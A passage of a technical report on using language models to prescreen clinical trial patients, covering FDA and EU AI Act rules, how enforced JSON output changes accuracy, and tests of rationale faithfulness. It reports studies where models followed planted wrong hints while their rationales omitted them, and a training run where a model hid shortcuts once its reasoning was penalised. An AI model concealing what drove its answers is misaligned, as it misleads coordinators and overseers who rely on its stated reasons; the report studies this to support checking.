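The coordinators worried that the tool would recommend unsuitable patients and miss suitable ones. They said they would trust it more if they worked with the designers, saw it prove accurate, and could see the record behind its recommendations. An explanation can provide only the last of these. A hospital could provide evidence of accuracy by having coordinators screen a batch of patients independently and then showing them how the tool did on the same batch.

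After trying out explanations in Brown, Oguss and colleagues' study, physicians considered them more important than nurses did. The researchers suggest the two professions may use explanations differently in their work.

Professions are harder to compare across studies because each group commented on a different tool. The Emory clinicians wanted links to published research after seeing an alert based on it. Psychologists, too, might ask for page numbers if they had to check 60 criteria against a long chart.

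### The American rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded certain software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance of 29 January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
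2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

Clinical software therefore needs to provide an explanation only to avoid regulation as a device. A company can still sell a product that cannot provide one if the product meets the requirements for a device. The guidance is also non-binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth condition in other ways.

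*Step 6* of the FDA's online guide for developers lists what the agency recommends for that condition. The Kentucky system is a research prototype, but comparing it with the list shows what a similar product would still need.

| What the FDA recommends providing | What the Kentucky output provides |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the patients it is for | Nothing in the published example |
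| The medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, and its quality requirements | Some of the facts used, but not their source |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation | The names of the model and prompt template; no validation results yet |
| Relevant facts about the patient, and what is unknown | A rationale for each criterion and a list of missing data |

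The FDA accepts much of this information in the product's labelling, so it doesn't have to appear in every report. The agency warns against information overload. It recommends giving priority to the information most relevant to the decision, with more detail available as appropriate, which is essentially what a summary-first report does.

As an example of software that meets the fourth condition, the guidance describes a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure, describes how the patient's data match the criteria in practice guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the condition, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, partly because it does not adequately disclose what information it uses or which variables influenced the recommendation.

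The "basis" for a language model's decision can mean the protocol and the facts in the chart, which a coordinator can check without knowing anything about the model. It can also mean the process that produced the decision.

The FDA seems to want some of both, because it says professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. A model can easily write a convincing but unfaithful account of its logic, as in the referral-letter example. The agency says developers may sometimes need usability testing, which can show whether professionals understand an explanation, but it does not ask for a test of whether the explanation is faithful.

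### Does the rule cover trial prescreening?

The FDA gives no example of trial matching, so how the rules apply there is uncertain. Device law covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A hospital that searches its records to fill one study could argue that it is doing neither. If that is right, its software would not need the exclusion.

A system that starts with a cancer patient and looks for suitable trials is closer to recommending treatment. The nearest example in the guidance is software that tells a professional when a patient is in the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The agency does not regulate this software as a device if it also meets the fourth condition. But unlike an approved drug label, which is an established reference, a trial protocol describes a treatment that researchers are still testing.

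If a trial-matching product did need the exclusion, it might not qualify because of who reads its output. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification to administer health care. The licensed nurses among CHAI's intended users clearly meet that definition, but a coordinator with no clinical licence apparently does not. Developers could name the investigator as the intended user, but this would be a little artificial if coordinators did nearly all the reading.

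The exclusion also depends on the type of input. Software that reads a radiologist's written report uses medical information, but software that analyses the CT scan itself fails the first condition. A developer who gave the model the images to solve the Kentucky system's missing-scan problem would therefore lose the exclusion.

Urgency is less of a concern for most trials. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A coordinator looking for patients with diabetes has time for that review, though one with an hour to enrol a stroke patient may not.

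Whatever the software's legal status, a person must decide whether a patient is eligible. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* that good clinical practice leaves this decision with the investigator, who cannot delegate it to a system. They recommend that, before the patient goes into the screening log, a coordinator check the model's result against the source record and the hospital document a human decision. They also want an inspector to be able to reconstruct any decision that AI influenced, which would require source references as well as an audit trail like Kentucky's.

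### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main transparency and oversight duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks.

Under Article 14, the developer must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

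The Act therefore makes the override that the Emory nurse practitioner demanded a legal requirement. Neither the Act nor the FDA requires anyone to show the reasoning trace. For a trial report, a clear rationale, an honest account of the system's accuracy and a working "reject" button would probably meet most of what clinicians and regulators ask for.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, but as Wójcik and colleagues explain, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk obligations. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

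Annex III includes emergency patient triage but does not mention trial recruitment. A prescreening tool is more likely to be classified as high-risk because it is a medical device, but only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Whether that exemption covers a commercial product for recruiting trial patients is debatable.

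### Stated trust and actual reliance

The surveys and interviews show what people want, and the rules set out what developers must or should provide. Neither shows whether a hospital's coordinators will make better decisions. One of the Danish psychologists explained, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but a reader who trusts a model for that reason would also trust one that shared their mistakes.

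Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust. Of these, 41 relied at least partly on users' self-reports, and 17 observed what users did. Only six used measures of calibration, such as how often people trusted the AI appropriately. They caution against treating an increase in reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

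Strong and colleagues also identified 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features improved accuracy or made the AI easier to interpret. But 22 showed that the format mattered, with some explanations adding mental effort or leading users to rely too much on the AI. The counts overlap because some studies found both benefits and harms.

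## How a required output format affects the model's answer

A schema can change the content of a model's answer as well as its layout. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. The developer asks for JSON in the prompt, may also enforce it while the model writes, and chooses the order of the fields. Each of these choices can separately affect the answer.

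### Blocking invalid tokens

A model can fail to follow a request for JSON. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three small models edit 70 admission notes from a Taiwanese hospital and return the result as JSON. Mistral-7B still gave unusable output for about a fifth of the notes after a retry. With a JSON schema enforced, all three models returned valid JSON every time.

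Constrained decoding does this by changing the token probabilities. In the kidney example, the schema allows "met", "not met" or "not enough information" as a status. Suppose the model has just opened the status field, and the next token has these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| met | 36% | 60% |
| not | 24% | 40% |
| probably | 30% | 0% |
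| unclear | 10% | 0% |

No permitted status begins with "probably" or "unclear", so the software sets the probabilities of both words to zero. It then divides the other probabilities by their total, 60%, so that they add up to 100%. If it picks "not", it can pick only "met" or "enough" next, and it continues this way until the field is complete.

The redistribution doesn't depend on what the answers mean. A model about to write "unclear" was presumably closer to "not enough information" than to "met", yet six of those ten percentage points go to "met". A coordinator who saw "probably met" might have checked the chart, but the schema doesn't allow that answer.

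### Reasons before the verdict

If the status field comes before the reasoning field, the model writes the status first, so the written reasoning cannot influence it. The model then writes the reasoning with the status already in its context, which influences what it writes.

This changes if the model reasons beforehand. DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace before its JSON, so the Kentucky system's headline can draw on that trace even though the summary comes first in the assessment. With reasoning switched off, the same field order would make the model choose a headline before it had assessed any criteria.

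The remedy is to have the model generate the reasons first:

```
{
  "criterion": "eGFR of at least 45 in the past 3 months",
  "evidence": ["52 in January", "43 on 28 March, in hospital"],
  "reasoning": "Latest value is below 45; recovery noted, no number",
  "status": "not enough information"
}
```

The overall status would come after the last criterion in the model's output. Readers would still see it at the top of the page, because a renderer looks up each field by name and can print it anywhere. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) uses this order for clinical classification, with a "reason" of up to 600 characters followed by a "label". Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, though they may still not be what decided it.

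A required format can make a model much less accurate if it leaves no room for reasoning. In Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems in free text. When a setting forced it to return only the arguments for a program, it generally wrote no working and solved 10%. In Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026), four small models averaged 26.8% with a schema for the answer alone, 36.5% with a schema that also had a rationale, and 40.7% when they reasoned in free text and formatted the answer afterwards. Ray used only 20 problems per type of task and varied whether the schema had a rationale, not where the rationale appeared, so the results support putting it first only indirectly.

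Even the names of the fields can affect the model's answer. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), changing only the names raised or lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, depending on the model. A team that renames a field from "reasoning" to "justification" should therefore rerun its tests.

### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

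In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to separate the loss in performance caused by requesting a format from the loss caused by enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, with answers in free text or one of four formats, including JSON. Six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other four were available only through their companies' services.

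On the three reasoning tasks, the open models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced that format. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format in the prompt. All six models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points without enforcement and 2.3 to 8.7 points with it.

Three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did slightly better when asked for a format. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when JSON was enforced, but enforcing XML, another data format, lowered its mathematics score by 59 points because the model wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

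A likely reason the open models lost accuracy is that they wrote out less of their reasoning. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question in 71% of cases. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

Letting the models reason before formatting their answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. In one version, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model write a reasoning trace before its formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11.

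Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, came to the opposite conclusion about asking and enforcing. The book reports three open models' accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems, averaged over five runs with reasoning traces switched off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
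| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Two of the three models did better when asked for JSON, but all three did worse when forced to produce it. Verma warns that gpt-oss-20b's result with forced JSON is noisy.

Llama does not seem to lose 25 points whenever a format is enforced. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models on taking orders, enforcing the format changed the same model's score from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking an order requires little reasoning, while a word problem requires several steps. A schema with no room for those steps could produce a loss like the one Verma reports, but this is a guess because the chapter doesn't print the schema.

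Fan's results also suggest that the effect of a format depends on the difficulty of the task. On easy mathematics, no format made a significant difference to any of the four models in the main test. On hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to fill in a long schema with fields for its approach, steps and checks. It scored 80.7% when asked for the same content in prose.

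Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model. The difference is probably due largely to Fan's long schema, which used up the space allowed for the answer, so the software often cut Haiku off before it finished. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough space. Fan also found that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a difficult mathematics competition, a net loss of seven answers out of 133.

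If Fan is right, a trial report would lose little accuracy on criteria such as age. The errors would occur on ambiguous criteria, such as kidney function, where the two results conflict. These are the criteria that a reviewer most needs the model to have reasoned through.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could extract facts from a text into a schema. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.3% of the time, but because mistakes add up across a record, fewer than half of its records were right in every field.

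One meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error the schema could not detect.

Singh and colleagues tried schema enforcement on three models, and the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Their scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong if the answer key had "American", so a human reader would accept some of the answers marked wrong. They also switched reasoning off where they could, and they work for the company behind one of the tested models.

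Verma found a similar gap when models had to call a program with the right arguments. Without schema enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time, but about 55% were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither rate.

On very small models, enforcement can make the gap much wider. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks:

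| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The first column slightly overstates how well asking for JSON works, because many of the correct answers were in broken JSON that a program could not use. Counting only usable answers, the two methods almost tie, at 12.0% and 11.0%. The change in the last row matters more for a hospital, because broken JSON triggers an error message that somebody investigates, while a wrong answer in valid JSON goes straight into the report.

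Ray's calendar test is more worrying because its JSON was valid throughout. A 1.5-billion-parameter model booked 91.5% of meetings correctly when asked for JSON and 48.0% when forced to produce it. Nearly all the new errors were in the meeting's length. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

Larger models seem to be less affected by a required format, at least when they only have to choose a label. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) had models sort bank customers' questions into fixed categories. Restricting the output to those categories turned 11.6% of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. For a 31-billion-parameter model, it changed nothing. Choosing a criterion's status is a similar task, although the reading it requires is much harder.

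### A proof that enforcement does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that enforcement cannot lower a model's accuracy under certain conditions:

- The prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning before the answer are the same with and without enforcement.
- The correct answer is one that the constraint permits.
- At every step, the model gives at least one permitted token a probability above zero.

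The proof follows from the division in the worked example. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without enforcement, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step along that answer. With enforcement, the probability becomes:

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

No *Z* can be more than 1, so the result cannot be smaller than *P*.

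Suppose the correct status for the kidney criterion is "not enough information". The model picks "not" 24% of the time. After "not", it picks "enough" 50% of the time, "met" 45% and something invalid 5%. Without enforcement, it writes the correct status 12% of the time. Enforcement raises this to 0.12 / (0.60 × 0.95), or 21%.

The theorem holds here, and enforcing the format improves accuracy. But it also raises the probability of a valid but wrong status from 47% to 79%, because it turns "probably" and "unclear" into definite verdicts, which are more likely to mislead a coordinator.

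Nguyen and colleagues also count any output in the wrong format as wrong. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics when they asked for JSON without enforcing it, and 86.7% when they enforced the format and limited answers to non-negative whole numbers. The model could do the arithmetic, since it scored above 80% with other formats, but almost none of its answers matched the required JSON exactly when the format was not enforced. They list JSON inside code-block markers and working written out before the JSON as typical failures.

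Most of the measured losses do not conflict with the proof. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, most of the accuracy loss came from changing the prompt, which the proof holds fixed. Nguyen and colleagues' results are also consistent with the proof, with models often doing worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely first. Enforcing the format from the first token can also change the reasoning, because it prevents a model from writing its working before the JSON. The proof does not settle that case in general. This change in reasoning may account for some of the losses Verma measured.

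Ray's calendar result is harder to explain this way. If every answer already fits the format, enforcement has nothing to block and should change nothing. The enforced format may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or field order, so that the model had to write something it otherwise would not have. A software fault is also possible. Ray found that one model's accuracy changed when a different program enforced the same schema, but did not identify the cause of the calendar errors.

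### Tests on clinical text

Most of these experiments used mathematics, puzzles or general text. *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinical experiment at University Hospital Bonn. Five models read 100 radiology request forms, written by a radiologist to resemble real ones. For each form, they chose the type of scan, body region, contrast phases and urgency.

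| Model | All four choices right, free text | All four choices right, structured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 41% |
| medgemma-27b | 31% | 34% |

The study's structured and free-text versions differed in more than format. The structured version made the models choose from fixed options, including 31 body regions, while the free-text version let them describe the scan in their own words. Radiologists judged every free-text answer by hand, but they reviewed structured answers only when a program found that they differed from the reference. The researchers also used the two closed models through their websites and describe token-level enforcement only for the open ones. GPT-5-Thinking's loss may therefore come from the fixed options or the scoring rather than from JSON. Gemini's gain is less certain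 than it looks, because its confidence intervals overlap and the researchers had said they would count only differences without overlap.

The open models' overall scores stayed steady, but some component scores changed. With the structured format, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on contrast phases fell from 86% to 72%, while its accuracy on urgency rose from 51% to 61%.

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested open models on finding and labelling medical terms in clinical text. Enforcing a schema hardly affected seven of them. Two others, designed to reason before answering, did much worse when the schema applied to their whole response, and one found no correct terms at all. Both improved when the schema applied only to the final answer, leaving them free to reason first, but this setup also allowed them more text.

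Yang and colleagues' admission-note study used real hospital records but did not measure whether the edits were medically correct. The models differed in how well they preserved the numbers in the notes, even when all their JSON was valid. None of these studies tested trial prescreening.

### Running an open-weight model in a hospital

A hospital that runs its own model is more exposed to these problems than one that buys access to a recent closed model. It may also have to enforce the output format in software. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, models compressed to run on local computers never produced valid JSON without such enforcement.

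On this evidence, the safest design is to let the model reason freely and enforce the schema only on the final answer, with the reasons before the status. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 can do this in one call if the software waits until the trace ends before enforcing the schema. Other models may need a second call to convert the answer to the schema, which Lee and colleagues estimate roughly doubles the amount of text. At Kentucky's average of 950 trials per patient, this would add 950 calls for each patient, so a hospital might skip the second call for trials the patient clearly fails on age or diagnosis.

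The schema needs a value the model can choose when the answer is uncertain. The length limit must leave room for both the reasoning and the JSON. Verma at first measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 27% on problems where it normally scores about 92%, because the software cut off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer.

The results vary so much between models that a hospital has to test its own. It could take 100 past patients for whom coordinators have already decided eligibility and run the model on their records in three ways: requesting JSON, enforcing JSON, and letting the model reason freely before it answers. For each criterion, the hospital should count the correct statuses and those that fit the schema but are wrong. It should repeat the test whenever the model, the schema or the software that enforces it changes.

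## Tests of whether stated reasoning drives the decision

Reasons placed before the status can influence it. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can't inspect its internals to check whether the reasons affected the status. But it can change the input, run the model again and compare the answers, as the engineer did with the referral letter.

Researchers test whether a medical model's stated reasoning drives its decision by deleting evidence that the model cited, planting a hint to see whether the stated reasoning mentions it, or rewording the question without changing its meaning. A related test changes a pivotal condition, which is a fact about the case that would reverse the decision if it were different. The three main medical studies, all from 2026, use multiple-choice exam questions, which are easier to score than trial criteria but less like a coordinator's work.

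### Deleting the cited evidence

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, work through the case of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which finding is most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, a feature of DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts in support. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again:

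| Concept removed | Answer | Did the concept count as driving the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal physical features | Unchanged | No |
| Heart abnormality | Changed | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the rationale scored 60%. The concepts in the last two rows are the model's own conclusions, and neither term appears in the shortened case that the paper prints. If there was nothing to remove, the answer may have changed by chance.

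Across 150 questions and six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. This share ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. They used 100 US-style licensing exam questions from MedQA, which Bolla and colleagues also used. Each model returned JSON with up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question, followed by its answer. The researchers then masked one quotation at a time.

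| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before masking | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy after masking | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Maskings that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Maskings that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Maskings that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that removing evidence helped more often than it hurt. But the two rows have different denominators. GPT-5 began with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so masking cost it about 4.6 right answers on average and gained it about 2.5. All three models became less accurate. (The paper's text puts Claude's loss at one point, but the rates in the table imply seven or eight.)

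A low score also doesn't prove that a model ignored its stated evidence. In one question, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The answer is Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When the researchers masked "recurrent bacterial infections", the question still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Silver hair also points to only one of the five options, so a model that used all the evidence could lose the blood result and still answer correctly. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same general objection, that deleting one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats other information. Deleting several pieces of evidence together would help.

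### Why wrong answers scored higher

Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 21.2% of correct answers and 39.8% of incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant for five of the six models. They call this difference the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons.

A simpler explanation is that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and almost any change to the question can change an uncertain answer. A model that chose between two options by tossing a coin would change its answer after half of all deletions and score 50%, even though it used none of its stated reasons.

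Several results fit this explanation. Scores were higher on harder questions and lower where a model gave the same answer every time. OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, varied its answer in about 27% of repeated runs with nothing deleted, and its faithfulness score was 28%. Chance can't explain everything, since MedGemma-27B varied in only 4% of runs and scored 23%. But in Afolabi and colleagues' test, too, wrong answers changed more easily than right ones.

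Neither study subtracts the rate at which answers would have changed anyway. Researchers could estimate that rate by deleting an irrelevant phrase of similar length. Until someone does this, the paradox is poor evidence that correct answers are based on worse reasons.

### Editing the case and the reasoning trace

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested reasoning traces rather than rationales. They collected about 364,000 responses from 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Eleven were small open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the 14 is a current frontier model.

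In the first experiment, the researchers edited a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. Across the open-weight models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor what the trace mentioned. The trace mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases.

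Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A trace that leaves out the patient's new age may still be faithful if age made no difference. The mountain sickness trace is a clearer failure because it misstates the question.

In the second experiment, the researchers damaged the trace by cutting it short, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word, inserting filler or swapping two steps, and then had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and GPT-4o scored 85% with or without the damage. However, the model could still see the question and may have solved it again. The result therefore shows that the models could do without the original trace, but not that they had ignored it.

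Finally, when nine open-weight models answered without writing a trace, their median accuracy was 0.4 points higher. Many exam questions, such as which drug prevents mountain sickness, test recall and can be answered without reasoning. Reasoning helped much more on the hard mathematics problems in the studies of output formats. It probably helps with a criterion that has two conflicting kidney results more than it does with recall questions, but less than with hard mathematics.

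Xu and colleagues call a reasoning trace "decorative" if it does not drive the model's answer. In their terms, an unfaithful trace also misdescribes what did drive the answer. They note that a decorative trace may still help someone check the answer.

### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy collapsed:

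| | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Rationales that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

A program searched the rationales for phrases like "based on the hint", so it may have missed less explicit mentions. Claude followed about 80% of the wrong hints whether or not its rationale mentioned them.

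Developers train models to follow users' instructions, so it is not very surprising that a model defers to a line labelled as a hint. It is more worrying that the rationales did not admit the hint's influence. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without the hint shows that it changed many of them, yet the rationales gave other reasons. This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the deletion results, because the researchers know what influenced the answer and can see that the rationale omits it.

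In a patient's record, the equivalent would be the compliment in the referral letter or an old note reading "looks eligible". A hospital could add such a sentence to the records of patients whose eligibility it has already settled, then count how often the model changes the status and how often its rationale mentions the sentence.

### Rewording the question

For the rewording test, Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write three new versions of each question. The share of versions on which a model kept its original answer ranged from 49% for OpenBioLLM-8B to 90% for MedGemma-27B. If an answer changes while the facts stay the same, the facts alone can't explain it.

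It is hard to be sure a rewording is harmless, though. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of the three versions. That version, as printed, replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", which gives a doctor less information.

Passing the test shows little about faithfulness, because a model that always based its answer on a compliment in the referral letter would keep that answer however someone reworded the rest of the record.

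Two models agreeing on an answer is also limited support for the reasons they give. In the same study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average they shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either one cited. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers matched concepts, because repeated runs of a single model overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

### Where the measures disagree

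Each study's headline percentage measures something different:

| | Afolabi and colleagues | Bolla and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tested | Rationale | Rationale | Reasoning trace |
| Change | Mask a quoted phrase | Remove a cited concept | Edit the question or the trace |
| Headline result | About 10% of maskings changed the answer | 23.3% of removals changed the answer | 72.9% of question edits changed neither trace nor answer |

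The measures can rank the same model differently. OpenBioLLM-8B ties for second of six on Bolla and colleagues' faithfulness score, but in Xu and colleagues' study only two of the 11 open-weight models ignored an edit more often than it did. Bolla and colleagues give credit whenever an answer changes, while Xu and colleagues also check whether the trace mentions the edit. OpenBioLLM's traces are only about 21 words long, which leaves little room to mention one.

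Results for two versions of DeepSeek-R1 show a similar conflict. The larger one had the highest score in Bolla and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues tested a smaller one, and in over a third of cases it changed its answer without mentioning the edit. Bolla and colleagues would count such changes as a sign of faithfulness, while Xu and colleagues count them as a failure.

The studies also differ on whether the order of the options matters. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, but this had little effect on how often they chose B when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the options lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 38.8 points. The studies used different models and different tests, and either could explain the gap.

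A single published score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. The hint test seems the most useful for a hospital to repeat because its result is the easiest to interpret.

### Why a good rationale is weak evidence

An experienced coordinator might hope to recognise bad reasoning by reading it. An early trial-matching study shows why this often fails. Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, had GPT-4 judge diabetic patients' records against 13 criteria. Two clinicians then compared 486 of its rationales with the records:

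| Clinicians' rating of the rationale | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 67% |
| Partly correct | 8% | 8% |
| Incorrect | 3% | 25% |

The clinicians at least partly accepted 97% of GPT-4's rationales for right decisions and 75% of those for wrong ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Some of the decisions marked wrong may have been right. Wornow and colleagues suggest that the answer key contains errors or that clinicians can reasonably differ, and the two experts who wrote the key agreed only moderately with each other. So 75% is probably too high an estimate of how often a rationale makes a real mistake look sound.

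Even so, a bad rationale is a useful warning. At these rates, if a model made 100 decisions and got 93 right, clinicians would reject about three rationales for right decisions and two for wrong ones, so two of the five rejected rationales would accompany a mistake. But the clinicians would accept the rationales for the other five mistakes.

Ratings also depend on the reader. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors considered GPT-5's answers the most accurate and Gemini's the least. The laypeople found Gemini's the easiest to understand and GPT-5's the hardest, but rated the three about equally overall. None of these ratings measures whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answer.

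Developers could make the problem worse by training models on such ratings. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not show that it took fewer. The run was not a medical experiment, but it suggests that a model rewarded for reasoning that coordinators liked might stop mentioning the compliment in the referral letter while continuing to rely on it. It seems safer to use readers' ratings to improve the report's layout and wording, and to leave the reasoning trace out of that training.

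### Checking the claims instead

A coordinator may not need a faithful rationale. They can check a rationale without knowing what led the model to its decision, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. For example, a rationale might state that the protocol requires an eGFR of at least 45 in the past three months, and that the patient's only result in that period is 52, on page 12. If both claims are true, the patient meets the criterion, regardless of why the model wrote "met".

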